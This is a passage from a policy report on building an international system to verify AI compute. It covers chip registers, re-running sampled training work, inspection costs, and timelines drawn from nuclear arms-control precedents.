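Another option is to limit the connections between chips. Large training runs need fast connections among thousands of chips, while a finished model can run on a much smaller group. Inspectors could therefore require slow connections between small groups of chips, which would hinder training without stopping ordinary use. Scher and Thiergart think this would take one to two years with existing network equipment. But new training methods need less communication, and Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet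 connections between continents. Those models are small by current standards, but the limit might not stay effective for long.

Re-running a sample of the work would give much stronger evidence. Scher and Thiergart and Harack and colleagues describe the main elements, which fit together as follows:

1. The operator declares each job and keeps a record of its code, data and settings, with regular snapshots of the weights.
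2. Devices in the AI data centre produce a "commitment" for the data passing between the chips. This is a short code that reveals nothing about the data but would no longer match if anyone altered them.
3. The inspectors choose a few segments of the job, and the operator sends the full records for those segments, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides have built and guard.
4. Computers there confirm that the records match the commitments, repeat the calculation and test whether the job obeyed the rules.
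5. Only the result leaves the building.

The inspectors then add up the computation they have verified and subtract it from the most the site's chips could have done in that time. If too little is left over for a forbidden training run, the site has complied. The total is hard to calculate because chips often repeat calculations to save memory, so a run that nominally takes 10²⁵ operations might use 50% more.

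Baker, Kulp and colleagues list what researchers still have to develop: a reliable way to show from network traffic that a group of chips did only the declared work, tests for code or data designed to fool a partial re-run, and tamper-proof enclosures for servers. They think researchers can plausibly solve these problems, but warn that until then operators could probably get around the technical checks.

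The timetable depends heavily on the choice of hardware. Devices built into AI chips could monitor the most, but Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and that they would take another four years to become widespread. The total is five and a half to eight years. Rivals would also have to trust the design, and Harack and colleagues point out that nobody can inspect the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

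Separate devices attached to cables or servers avoid much of this. Older factories could make them, and rival states could supervise production together. Harack and colleagues think a focused effort might design, build and install them in as little as several months. That seems too short for a complete system. They acknowledge that the difficulty, cost and time of large-scale use are unknown, and Scher and Thiergart expect that producing enough sensors for millions of chips could take many months or a couple of years.

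By 2026 this work had reached the pilot stage. Amodo, an engineering firm, was building a trial system that re-runs work on one rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, had equipped several racks for testing. A government-funded team was trying to defeat the checks on those racks and was publishing both its failures and its successes. Trying to defeat the checks is the right kind of test, but a rack typically holds a few dozen chips, and a large training run uses many thousands.

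Researchers also seem to be converging on a design. In *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, the blogger nacicankaya reports that a group of researchers mostly agreed on a minimum version, which would add devices to existing sites and use a verification cluster that lets very little information out. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* sets out a similar plan, which avoids the need for chips that both sides trust by strictly controlling how information moves.

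### A data office that cannot share its data

The body would need a counterpart to the International Data Centre to collect declarations, run the checks and report to members. The hardest part to build would be the neutral data centre. Scher and Thiergart give a range of one to six years for that facility because it could be secured in two ways. The quicker way relies on guards, tight limits on outgoing data and on-site staff with little outside contact, while the slower one may require new chips.

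The International Data Centre in Vienna gives governments raw readings, which they can analyze themselves if they distrust the Centre's analysis. An AI data office could not share its raw data without revealing the secrets it had promised to protect. Members would see only the office's results, so they would have to agree beforehand on the software, the tests and the people who run them.

The test-ban signatories could do without formal acceptance of their monitoring system because its data were useful anyway. A verdict from an AI data office, given without the underlying data, would be of little use to a government that had not accepted the office's system. The members would therefore need something close to formal acceptance before the office began operating. The Preparatory Commission has never completed that step for the test-ban network.

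### Trained staff

The earliest evidence could come from whistleblower programmes, interviews with employees and national intelligence work. Baker, Kulp and colleagues consider these the most readily available kinds of verification because they need little new technology. But a secret project with a few loyal staff might produce no whistleblowers. Harack and colleagues would use such methods alongside technical checks, not as the sole basis for an agreement.

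The technical work needs specialists in chips, networks, security and machine learning. For the methods of medium difficulty, such as re-running work, Scher and Thiergart think fewer than 200 experts could make the necessary technical advances in about a year. Putting many methods into practice would then take thousands of people, and they assume that recruiting them would be easy if governments cared enough.

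The IMS suggests that an AI monitoring body could run short of staff before it ran short of money. In its first year, the Commission had money for more site surveys than its staff could organise. An AI monitoring body would also have to recruit from the companies it inspected, which can pay far more, and every member state would want to vet inspectors with access to its developers' secrets.

### How many sites, and where

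The IMS needs 337 facilities in 89 countries, many of them on remote islands or in polar regions. The number of large AI data centres may be similar. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2023 estimate of about 500 data centres of all kinds worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts. Baker gives a range of 100 to 1,000 large data centres and presumes that far fewer have the most advanced AI chips. Both estimates are several years old, and companies have built many more data centres since.

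The sites' location is a clearer advantage. Gomes cites 2025 data on clusters of GPUs, the chips that do most AI work. The United States had about three-quarters of the world's computing performance in these clusters and China about 15 per cent, so two governments could open roughly 90 per cent of the total to inspection. The sites also have roads, power and fast network connections, which many test-ban stations lacked.

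But an AI monitoring body would need both the United States and China. The IMS detected North Korea's 2006 test without data from China's main stations, which began sending it to Vienna more than seven years later. An AI monitoring body would miss most of the capacity it was set up to monitor if the United States stayed out, and about a seventh of the world's capacity if China did, in the country the United States would most want to check.

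The number of sites also depends on how large a site must be before the body monitors it. Scher and Thiergart worry that several groups of about 5,000 chips could jointly carry out a large training run. By their power figures, 5,000 H100s draw about 6.5 megawatts, so a 10-megawatt threshold would miss a site of that size. Lowering the threshold to one megawatt would bring in thousands or tens of thousands of data centres. Most would hold no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm that. The body could begin with a few hundred sites but might have to cover many more later.

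### What inspections might cost

Baker's 2023 study compares the inspection of AI chips with the IAEA's nuclear inspections.

| Measure | Nuclear inspections | AI chip inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 2,900 inspections a year | 100–1,000 large data centres to inspect |
| Items examined each year | About 165,000 | 58,000–580,000 |
| Lost production, as a share of gross world product | 0.002% | 0.006% |

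If the AI monitoring body made as many visits as the IAEA, it could inspect each large data centre 3 to 29 times a year.

The nuclear figure for items examined is the sum of 25,000 seals and an estimated 140,000 other items. Baker calculated the 140,000 by assuming that inspectors take inventory at 80 per cent of 700 facilities and examine 250 items at each.

For AI, Baker assumed that a serious violation would need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year. The world would have 2.5 billion suitable chips, far more than existed, and inspectors would want a 90 per cent chance of catching the violation. If they pick chips at random, the number they must examine each year is:

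F × log(1 − p) ÷ log(1 − M/N)

Here F is the number of inspection rounds a year, p is the chance of detection, M is the number of chips in the violation and N is the total number of chips. With one round a year, detecting a violation that uses 100,000 chips requires a sample of about 58,000, and detecting one that uses 10,000 chips requires about 580,000.

Inspectors would need to examine far fewer chips if the calculation used a realistic number of chips in the world. Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that there were a few million high-performance AI chips. To have the same chance of catching a 10,000-chip violation, inspectors would need to examine about 700 chips a year if there were three million in total, and about 7,000 if there were 30 million.

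Baker estimated the production lost to inspections as a share of gross world product. For nuclear energy, the loss is 0.002 per cent, given that sales make up 0.4 per cent of gross world product and assuming that inspections close each plant for two days a year. For AI, inspectors would examine about 0.023 per cent of the chips each year, and each examination would put 100 chips out of use for a day. The loss would be 0.006 per cent under Baker's extreme assumption that AI chips produce the world's entire output. If they produced a tenth of it, the loss would be 0.0006 per cent, well below the nuclear figure.

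Baker calls these calculations very rough, but they give good reason to think that counting chips would be affordable. They leave out the cost of developing and making the devices that check computations, and any slowdown those devices cause. Baker expects that more research could reduce both to an acceptable level. The calculations also leave out the cost of finding undeclared chips, because a random sample can find missing or altered chips only if they are in the register.

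### Which delays would recur

Most of the delays that held up the IMS would affect an AI monitoring body too, though not all its parts equally.

| Delay in the nuclear network | Would it recur? | Parts most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment not ready | Yes | Checks on computations, neutral data centre |
| Slow approval of finished equipment | Yes, and probably worse | Devices inside AI data centres |
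| Hosts that stall or refuse | Yes, with fewer hosts but more at stake | Inspections, checks on computations |
| Customs, licences and missing legal agreements | Yes | Delivery of devices, entry of inspectors |
| Remote sites and harsh conditions | Rarely | None in particular |
| Too few staff at the start | Yes | Inspections, data office |

The closest precedent for the equipment is xenon detection, which still needed research when the Commission began and remains unfinished. Checks on AI computations are at a similarly early stage, although far more money and engineering talent could go into them.

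Slow certification would do more harm to AI monitoring than it did to the nuclear network, where uncertified stations could still send useful data. An AI company would not let an uncertified device near its model weights, and a rival state would not believe the device's readings, so the devices could not be used until they were certified. The register is an exception, because members could use even an incomplete list immediately.

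## Faster routes through national data and existing institutions

An AI monitoring body could start sooner by taking over records, inspectors or agreements that already exist. Inspectors began work within seven months of two nuclear agreements, in the Soviet Union in 1988 and in Iran in 2016. But they counted missiles, centrifuges and uranium at known sites, whereas most records of AI compute are company figures that no outsider has checked. The history of the IMS also suggests that a head start helps a system begin service much more than it helps complete it.

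### How much the old seismic stations helped

The IMS planners meant to reuse as much as they could. In May 1997 they proposed spending the first year's equipment money on existing stations and on regions with poor coverage, and they put off surveys of remote new sites. They also drew up a questionnaire asking signatories which stations they had and how good those stations were, according to the CTBTO.

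Reusing existing stations could save a lot of money. The planners budgeted $70,000 to upgrade an array, or group of linked seismometers, at Lahti in Finland, and $1.4 million to build one at Luxor in Egypt. But some old stations needed almost as much work as new ones. The array at Warramunga in Australia needed $800,000 of new equipment.

Around the end of 2002, the Commission certified twelve stations in about a month. Nine of the twelve were seismic, and CTBTO reported that all nine had existed before negotiators chose them for the network. The Czech, New Zealand and Philippine stations came from national earthquake networks. Researchers had used the German and Swedish stations to study test monitoring, and the Ukrainian and Kazakh stations had belonged to the Soviet Union's own monitoring system.

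The table compares the seismic stations, many of which already existed, with the other stations, most of which were new. The figures for 2001 and 2025 come from CTBTO, and those for about 2010 come from the European-Mediterranean Seismological Centre (EMSC).

| Station type | Completed by mid-2001 | Certified by about 2010 | Certified by end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seismic | 82 of 170 (48%) | 130 (76%) | 155 (91%) |
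| Hydroacoustic | 2 of 11 (18%) | 10 (91%) | 11 (100%) |
| Infrasound | 8 of 60 (13%) | 41 (68%) | 54 (90%) |
| Radionuclide | 11 of 80 (14%) | 59 (74%) | 73 (91%) |

The seismic stations had a big lead in 2001, but it had almost disappeared by 2010 and was gone by 2025. It was probably worth about five years at most, because by 2006 the Commission had certified 37 of the 60 infrasound stations, a larger share than the seismic stations had reached in mid-2001. This comparison is rough, because the 2001 figures include stations that only nearly met the specifications. Although the lead was short, it came in the years that mattered most for first service.

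Reuse also left the Commission dependent on the host states, which still run the auxiliary seismic stations (Sundod, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026, *International collaboration for sustaining CTBTO International Monitoring System auxiliary seismic stations*). In 2025 the secretariat was still presenting governments with options for treating these stations when it renews the network.

States with the right expertise could also build new stations themselves. France's Atomic Energy Commission built infrasound stations in Côte d'Ivoire and Mongolia, and France could deduct the cost from its dues the year after each station was certified. An AI monitoring body could use the same arrangement for the neutral data centres that check computations. The builder would have a good reason to finish the facility, because it would recover its costs only after the facility passed its tests.

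### What governments already record about compute

Old seismic stations could join the network after an upgrade because they all measured ground movement, whereas governments that keep records of compute measure different things from one another.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it, and this brings extra duties such as risk assessments and reports of serious incidents, Ansari explains. Developers must notify the European Commission of such models and document the compute and energy they used. The Commission's AI Office supervises these developers, and its files are probably the best official record of large training runs anywhere. However, the Act applies to models offered on the European market and exempts military ones, so the files would not include a model that a government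 trained in secret.

A US order of October 2023 also used cluster size as a criterion, requiring cloud companies to report any cluster that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had very fast internal connections. The government revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is workable, while conceding that nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a company had something to hide. The revocation is at least as good evidence that a government can end its reporting rules whenever it likes.

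The European and American thresholds would also have produced lists that are hard to combine. One of Nvidia's H100 chips performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training, and about twice that at a lower one. The American threshold therefore corresponded to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s. But 5,000 of them, running at 40 per cent of full speed, would pass the European threshold in about two months:

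10²⁵ ÷ (5,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 5 million seconds, or 58 days

A developer could therefore do a training run large enough for the European list on a cluster a tenth the size that Americans had to report. An AI monitoring body would first have to get its members to record the same information: the number and type of chips at each site, who owns them, and the operations used in each large run. Much like the 1997 questionnaire, this would take negotiation but no new technology.

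Export records could help trace chips that have left the country where they were sold. The United States requires licences to export chips above certain performance levels, and also controls exports of chipmaking machines. The licence files list buyers, quantities and destinations, but they are confidential, so the US government would have to agree to share them. They also don't cover chips that never leave the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing performance. Ansari points out that the controls alone cannot show how a buyer uses its chips, whether the chips went on to a third country, or whether a restricted customer is renting equivalent chips from a cloud company.

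Cloud companies could close part of that gap by checking who their customers are, as banks do. The 2023 order required American companies to verify their foreign customers' identities. A customer could still avoid attention by spreading its work over several companies, so the monitoring body would have to combine the companies' records. Ansari describes a proposal for providers to add up each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

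Analysts can use commercial satellite images to estimate a site's power use, and from that its approximate compute, without relying on anyone's honesty. They need to know which chips are inside, because at the rate of improvement Scher and Thiergart assume, chips three years newer could do about four times as much computing with the same electricity. Ansari found no published study of how often analysts using power readings would mistake other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, for AI training. Satellite images can help inspectors decide where to look, but they are weak evidence of a violation.

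### How the IAEA works with other inspectors

The IAEA shares its work with two regional bodies. The older is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, whose founding treaty took effect in January 1958 and gave it the power to inspect civil nuclear plants. Plant operators report their nuclear material to Euratom's inspectors, who now work for the European Commission. The inspectors check these accounts and pass them to the IAEA. IAEA inspectors often visit the plants with Euratom's inspectors, but the IAEA must reach its own conclusions. In 1992 the IAEA and Euratom agreed to share more equipment, training and laboratory work to avoid duplicating work.

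The arrangement took years to set up, even though Euratom already had inspectors. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and required its members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA inspections. Euratom, the member states concerned and the IAEA signed their agreement in April 1973, and it came into force in February 1977. Much of the difficulty was about trust. The Soviet Union had objected during the treaty negotiations that Euratom's members would in effect be inspecting themselves, and those members did not want IAEA inspectors to repeat the work of Euratom's.

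The other regional body is the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials, known as ABACC. The two countries had run rival nuclear programmes, and neither had accepted IAEA inspections of all its nuclear activities. In July 1991 they agreed to create ABACC, which began inspecting in 1992. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants. In December 1991 the two governments and ABACC also signed an agreement with the IAEA. It came into force in March 1994, and under it the IAEA again draws its own conclusions.

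ABACC is the more useful model for the United States and China, which have most of the world's AI chips and would not accept each other's word. Each could send inspectors to the other's AI data centres, and would have a strong motive to inspect them thoroughly. A small joint office could run the visits, and an international body could confirm the results. But checking AI computations could bring inspectors much closer to the other side's secrets than nuclear inspection does, because nuclear inspectors can weigh and measure material without learning how a plant's most secret equipment works. Cross-inspection could therefore begin with counting chips and add checks on computations once the technical methods are ready.

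### The national AI institutes

Nobody inspects AI data centres in this way yet. The closest equivalent is a network of government institutes that test AI models. In 2024 Belfield listed its members as institutes from ten countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, plus the EU's AI Office. China was not a member but had committed to setting up its own institute. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

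Its members have tested models together since November 2024, starting with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. They tested its academic knowledge, its tendency to make things up when answering from a given text, and its performance in several languages. In 2025 they tested AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, for problems such as leaking private data. These joint tests are useful practice for a monitoring body because the institutes have to agree on a method and explain why their results differ.

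The institutes' tests are much weaker practice for finding a hidden training run. Meta had published Llama's weights, so the institutes needed no special access to the company. The tests help to answer only one of the four questions that Baker, Kulp and colleagues ask about verification, which is whether declared models pass the agreed tests. An institute that tests one model cannot tell whether the developer has another. Britain's institute, one of the most experienced, tests models before release by agreement with the developers, who have no legal duty to take part.

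Belfield proposes that an international agency grow out of this network in five steps: run the first tests of advanced models, develop the network, agree on safeguards at international summits, start monitoring compliance, and try out audits and inspections of AI data centres. The order is politically sensible because each step requires a little more of the companies, but it leaves compute until last. If the members want information about chips within a few years, they should try out inspections while they develop the tests, starting with a country willing to open one of its own sites.

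### Starting with a few states

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty shows how fast two states can start inspecting each other. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The two countries signed it on 8 December 1987, it came into force on 1 June 1988, and inspections began on 1 July, less than seven months after the signing.

While the treaty awaited ratification, the United States created an inspection agency in January 1988, and staff practised on American bases before the treaty took effect. The inspectors' task was also simple. Both sides had exchanged lists of their missiles and where they kept them, and the inspectors mostly counted and measured what they found, as Baker describes. Each side could also station monitors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants.

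An agreement to count AI chips could start in a similar way. The United States and China would exchange lists of their largest AI data centres, and inspectors would check the number of chips at each. Washington and Moscow disclosed more sensitive sites under the INF Treaty and its successors, when they told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The INF timetable is a reasonable guide to how soon inspectors could count the chips. It is a poor guide to how soon they could check what the chips are computing, because the same chips can do both permitted and forbidden work, whereas a missile is plainly banned or allowed.

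The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran started almost as fast. Iran and six powers concluded it on 14 July 2015, without a formal signature, and the IAEA began monitoring under its terms six months later, on 16 January 2016. The inspectors needed less time than that, because much of the delay was to let Iran remove centrifuges and take other steps that the IAEA then confirmed. An interim deal reached in November 2013 had taken effect in eight weeks.

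Both figures depend on the IAEA already working in Iran. Iran's basic inspection agreement had been in force since 1974, so the inspectors had offices, equipment and experience of the sites, and the new deals mainly gave them more to do. No organisation has a comparable base for monitoring AI. The deal was also fragile. The United States left it in 2018, and in 2021 Iran stopped applying the measures that had given inspectors their widest access.

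### The Paris Call and Amodei's proposals

The most recent small-group agreement on advanced AI is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the leaders of nine states as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. It also lists nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six states and ten companies. That count leaves out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

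Some of the promises would help a monitoring body. The signatories want common methods for testing advanced models and a shared public collection of results. They promise to share information about serious incidents, and governments will offer whistleblowers confidential ways to report dangers. Developers promise to be able to shut their models down, even during training. They will support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves them a lot of room to refuse.

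The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that urgently need results. But it has no rules on compute and gives nobody the right to enter an AI data centre. As Stanciuc reports, it also sets no common limits on risk, and the French AI safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

The bigger problem is that neither the United States nor China signed, although the US Treasury secretary joined the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. Based on the figures Gomes cites, the signatory states together have at most about a tenth of the world's AI computing performance. The signatory companies matter more here than the states, because Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic use very large amounts of compute in the United States. They could volunteer some of their sites for trial inspections without waiting for the US government to sign, though they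 could also withdraw at any time.

The group might grow, since Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), and the G20 includes both the United States and China. But more small groups can also form and stay separate. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that in September 2026 leaders from more than twenty countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI. France did not sign, and it hosted its own call seven weeks later.

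Another possible starting point is American law. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that developers must improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. In November he proposed principles for laws on the leading developers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and a government power to block risky training. Another proposal is to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

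The most useful of the ideas for a monitoring body is "embedded evaluators with employee-like access" (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*), who would be outsiders working inside AI companies. They could learn about a planned training run before it began and compare the company's declarations with what its staff were doing. After a few years, a country that used them would have people with the right training for an international inspectorate.

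They would still be poor evidence for a rival state. China would have no more reason to trust evaluators answering to Washington than the Soviet Union had to trust Euratom. The waiting period would also put inspectors under pressure, because an international body would have to confirm within two or three months that a developer was complying with it. Determining whether an explosion was nuclear can take weeks with the IMS, and AI inspectors would have to answer a harder question in little more time.

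Who writes such laws also calls for care. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asked whether the industry should regulate itself. The proposals could be right even if they suit Anthropic. But developers should not choose or pay the evaluators, because a rival company or state would then have good reason to dismiss the evaluators' findings.

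### Starting incomplete

Baker advises building a limited monitoring system first and strengthening it when governments are willing. The main evidence is that all the strongest systems in nuclear arms control grew out of weaker ones. The IAEA's first inspection rules covered only research and experimental reactors. The agency extended them during the 1960s to all the nuclear facilities a state declared, and in the 1990s to the search for undeclared facilities in many states. It now makes unannounced visits, which governments would have regarded as an unacceptable breach of sovereignty early in its history.

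The first arms limits between Washington and Moscow also relied on satellites and other national intelligence. The two governments then accepted inspections for intermediate-range missiles, and later for the long-range missiles that mattered most to them. At each stage, they learned that inspectors could do their job without revealing too many secrets.

The IAEA's founding rules strongly affected how fast it could improve. Baker reports that members could adopt some changes, such as new inspection technology, by majority vote, while changes that widened the scope of inspections needed ratification in each country. The changes that needed ratification took years longer and still apply in fewer states. The IAEA also found in the 1990s that it had powers it had never used, including the right to take environmental samples. An AI monitoring body's founding agreement should therefore give it broad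 powers that it can leave unused at first, and let a majority of members approve new technical methods.

In the negotiations over the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. The nuclear powers eased that fear by offering to open their own civil plants to inspection. The United States and China could likewise open some of their own AI sites before asking smaller countries to accept inspections.

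Baker's history is less encouraging about the systems that never improved. Even if every strong system began as a weak one, most weak ones may stay weak. The 1963 test ban had no international monitoring system, and states took 33 years to agree on a treaty that provided for one. That treaty's on-site inspections are still unavailable because it has not entered into force. States are more likely to widen a system if they don't have to ratify something new, and even then they may need a shock to persuade them.

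IAEA inspectors had been checking Iraq's declared nuclear facilities while a secret weapons programme operated in buildings next to them. Outsiders found out only after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War, and the shock led governments to push through the reforms of the 1990s. With AI, a monitoring failure large enough to prompt similar reforms might do great harm before anyone could repair the system.

### How the shortcuts could fail

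Iraq left its secret nuclear programme out of its declarations. In the early 1990s, with the help of tips from other governments, the IAEA found that North Korea had given it false reports and was probably hiding facilities. Anyone who pools national data on AI has to plan for omissions, false reports and governments that stop reporting.

Baker explains why the negotiators of the IAEA's older inspection agreements left such a gap. According to experts, the negotiators tended to assume that intelligence agencies would find secret plants and report them, that most countries could not build a complete nuclear fuel industry on their own, and that wide access for inspectors was politically impossible. They also had no good way to detect hidden facilities. An AI monitoring body that relied on declarations would probably depend on very similar assumptions, with large clusters of chips in place of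 the fuel industry. New training methods that spread work over many small sites could make the assumption about large clusters out of date within a few years.

The IMS planners tried to guard against false data from the start. Besides requiring signed data, they recommended in 1997 that the International Data Centre compare readings from stations in the same region. If someone had tampered with an instrument before its data were signed, its readings would be inconsistent with those from nearby stations.

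Compute records allow a similar comparison. The number of chips that factories have made should equal the number in the members' registers plus those sold elsewhere, lost or scrapped. The figures would have to be very accurate, though, because an error of 1 per cent in a world total of three million chips is 30,000 chips, three times the smallest serious violation in Baker's calculations. Inspectors would still need to make random counts of chips and visit sites that nobody had declared.

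For quick starts, counting from the day of the deal leaves out most of the work, which was done beforehand, so the table also counts from an earlier point.

| Arrangement | From deal to first inspections | Earlier starting point | From that point to first inspections |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF Treaty | Under 7 months | First talks, November 1981 | 6½ years |
| Iran nuclear deal | 6 months | Talks with European governments, 2003 | About 12 years |
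| ABACC | At most 1½ years | Joint declaration on nuclear policy, November 1985 | 6 to 7 years |
| IAEA agreement with Euratom | Nearly 4 years until it took effect | Non-Proliferation Treaty in force, March 1970 | Nearly 7 years until it took effect |

Counting from the earlier dates overstates the effort, because the INF talks broke off for more than a year and the negotiations with Iran stalled repeatedly. But all of these arrangements built on earlier work. The six-month and seven-month figures apply to an AI agreement only if the states have already settled what to count, where inspectors may go and how to protect secrets. They could work on all three now, before agreeing on any limits.

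Countries outside a small group are a further problem. If two or three states limited large training runs, companies could move that work elsewhere, and members would worry that outsiders were getting ahead. The INF Treaty could work with two members because it covered missiles the two had pointed at each other and their allies. An AI agreement between the United States and China would leave out only about a tenth of today's computing performance, but that tenth would become more attractive to anyone who wanted to avoid the rules.

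| Route | Main danger | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pool national data | False or missing entries, or a government that stops reporting | Factory output records, random chip counts, a treaty duty to keep reporting |
| Use existing inspectors | Inspectors protect their own country's companies | Visits by the rival's inspectors, and international staff who reach their own conclusions |
| Start with a few states | Forbidden work moves to countries outside the group | Tracking of chip sales to non-members, satellite searches, open terms for joining |
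| Start incomplete | Cheating in the parts not yet covered, or no later improvement | A published list of gaps, a right to visit undeclared sites, fixed dates for reviewing the rules |

These checks would use up some of the time the shortcuts saved. The test-ban network limited the delay by letting governments use data from uncertified stations, and a register of AI chips could do the same. The body would share national figures with its members at once and mark each entry as unverified until inspectors had counted the chips.

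## Estimating the time needed and comparing it with AI progress

If serious talks began in January 2027, a small group of states that pooled their national records could have its first checked data on AI chips by about mid-2029. A new treaty body with its own inspectors would probably need until 2032. A system that also checks what the chips compute might win its members' formal acceptance between 2033 and 2035, if at all. These dates are rough sums of illustrative estimates for each stage, which readers can replace with their own.

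### The inputs

The estimates count time from when governments begin serious negotiations. The treaty body is open to all states and employs its own inspectors. In the small group, the United States, China and perhaps a few other states exchange lists of their AI data centres and count each other's chips.

First service here means that members receive a register of chips, with inspectors' counts for some of the sites. Formal acceptance covers the harder task of checking computations by re-running part of the declared work. The table gives low, middle and high estimates of each stage's duration in months.

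| Stage | Treaty body | Small group | Precedents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 20 / 32 / 72 | 8 / 20 / 72 | Treaty body: Iran deal, test-ban talks of 1994–1996, INF talks. Small group: Brazil and Argentina in 1990–1991, Iran deal, INF talks |
| Secretariat | 4 / 10 / 16 | 1 / 6 / 18 | Treaty body: Preparatory Commission, from its creation to the opening of its office (low) and to a staff of 110 (high). Small group: INF inspectors (low and middle), ABACC (high) |
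| Legal access | 6 / 27 / 46 | 2 / 6 / 27 | Treaty body: INF Treaty, then the IAEA's agreements with ABACC and with Euratom. Small group: Iran's interim deal, INF Treaty, the IAEA's agreement with ABACC |
| First chip counts | 1 / 3 / 6 | 1 / 3 / 6 | INF inspections (low), the 1997 plan for first operations in Vienna (middle and high) |
| Technical development | 12 / 36 / 72 | 12 / 36 / 72 | Estimates by Scher and Thiergart (low and high) and by Harack and colleagues (middle) |
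| Installation | 6 / 24 / 48 | 6 / 24 / 48 | Harack and colleagues (low), Scher and Thiergart (middle), the spread of new chips in Ansari's survey (high) |
| Testing | 10 / 18 / 60 | 10 / 18 / 60 | The 1997 plan for the International Data Centre (low), the third test by the Group of Scientific Experts (middle), the wait for the first system-wide test of the IMS (high) |

Some of these precedents make the negotiations look quicker than they were. The 20 months for Iran run from the interim deal of November 2013 to the final one of July 2015 and leave out a decade of earlier talks. The eight months for Brazil and Argentina run from their decision to set up a joint accounting system to the agreement that created ABACC, by which time they had been building trust for five years. The middle value for the treaty body's secretariat is just the midpoint between the other two.

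The last three rows are the same in both cases because a small group would need the same technology as a treaty body, and the United States and China have about 90 per cent of the computing performance that either would have to cover. The middle values for development and installation add up to five years, which is how long Harack and colleagues expect a serious effort to take.

### Adding up the stages

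Several stages can overlap. Governments can hire staff while parliaments ratify, so only the longer of those two stages counts. Researchers can start work on the first day of talks. Counting chips needs no new technology, so first service does not have to wait for them. The longest chains are therefore:

First service = agreement + the longer of secretariat and legal access + first chip counts

Formal acceptance = the longer of (a) agreement plus the longer of secretariat and legal access, and (b) technical development; then + installation + testing

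With the middle values, the treaty body reaches first service in 32 + 27 + 3 = 62 months. The technology is ready at month 36, but the treaty body doesn't get legal access until month 59, so formal acceptance takes 59 + 24 + 18 = 101 months. The small group reaches first service in 20 + 6 + 3 = 29 months. It gets legal access at month 26 but must wait until month 36 for the technology, so formal acceptance takes 36 + 24 + 18 = 78 months.

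| Result | Low | Middle | High | Middle date if talks begin in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small group, first service | 11 months | 29 months | 105 months | June 2029 |
| Treaty body, first service | 27 months | 62 months | 124 months | March 2032 |
| Small group, formal acceptance | 28 months | 78 months | 207 months | July 2033 |
| Treaty body, formal acceptance | 42 months | 101 months | 226 months | June 2035 |

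The low column assumes that every stage goes well, and the high column assumes that every stage goes badly. Both would be very unlikely if the stages were independent. But the stages are probably linked, because bad relations between Washington and Beijing would slow the agreement, the access and the testing. The high column therefore deserves more weight than independence would imply.

The IMS provides a check on the middle column. It reached first service 41 months after the treaty opened for signature, so the estimate of 30 months for the treaty body is a little optimistic. The estimate for formal acceptance is 69 months from signature, and the IMS has not reached that stage in thirty years. Members of an AI monitoring body would have a stronger reason to finish, but they still might not. If the IMS is typical, formal acceptance cannot be given a date.

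Governments could save time in two main ways. The first is to fund the technical research before there is an agreement, which costs little by their standards. Waiting until the signing would delay the small group by 20 months and the treaty body by nine. The second is to copy the test-ban signatories and set up a preparatory body that starts work before ratification, under letters exchanged with willing hosts. The treaty body could then reach first service in 32 + 10 + 3 = 45 months, almost a year and a half sooner, but only in countries that chose to open their sites.

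### If one stage stalls

The next table shows how many months later each result arrives when two years are added to one stage at a time, with all the others at their middle values.

| Stage delayed by 24 months | Treaty body, first service | Treaty body, acceptance | Small group, first service | Small group, acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | +24 | +24 | +24 | +14 |
| Secretariat | +7 | +7 | +24 | +14 |
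| Legal access | +24 | +24 | +24 | +14 |
| Technical development | 0 | +1 | 0 | +24 |
| Installation | 0 | +24 | 0 | +24 |
| Testing | 0 | +24 | 0 | +24 |

A two-year technical setback would delay the treaty body by only one month, because its legal work and ratification would still be under way, but it would delay the small group by the full two years. A forecaster who expects a global treaty should therefore focus mostly on ratification, while one who expects a deal between the United States and China should focus mostly on engineering.

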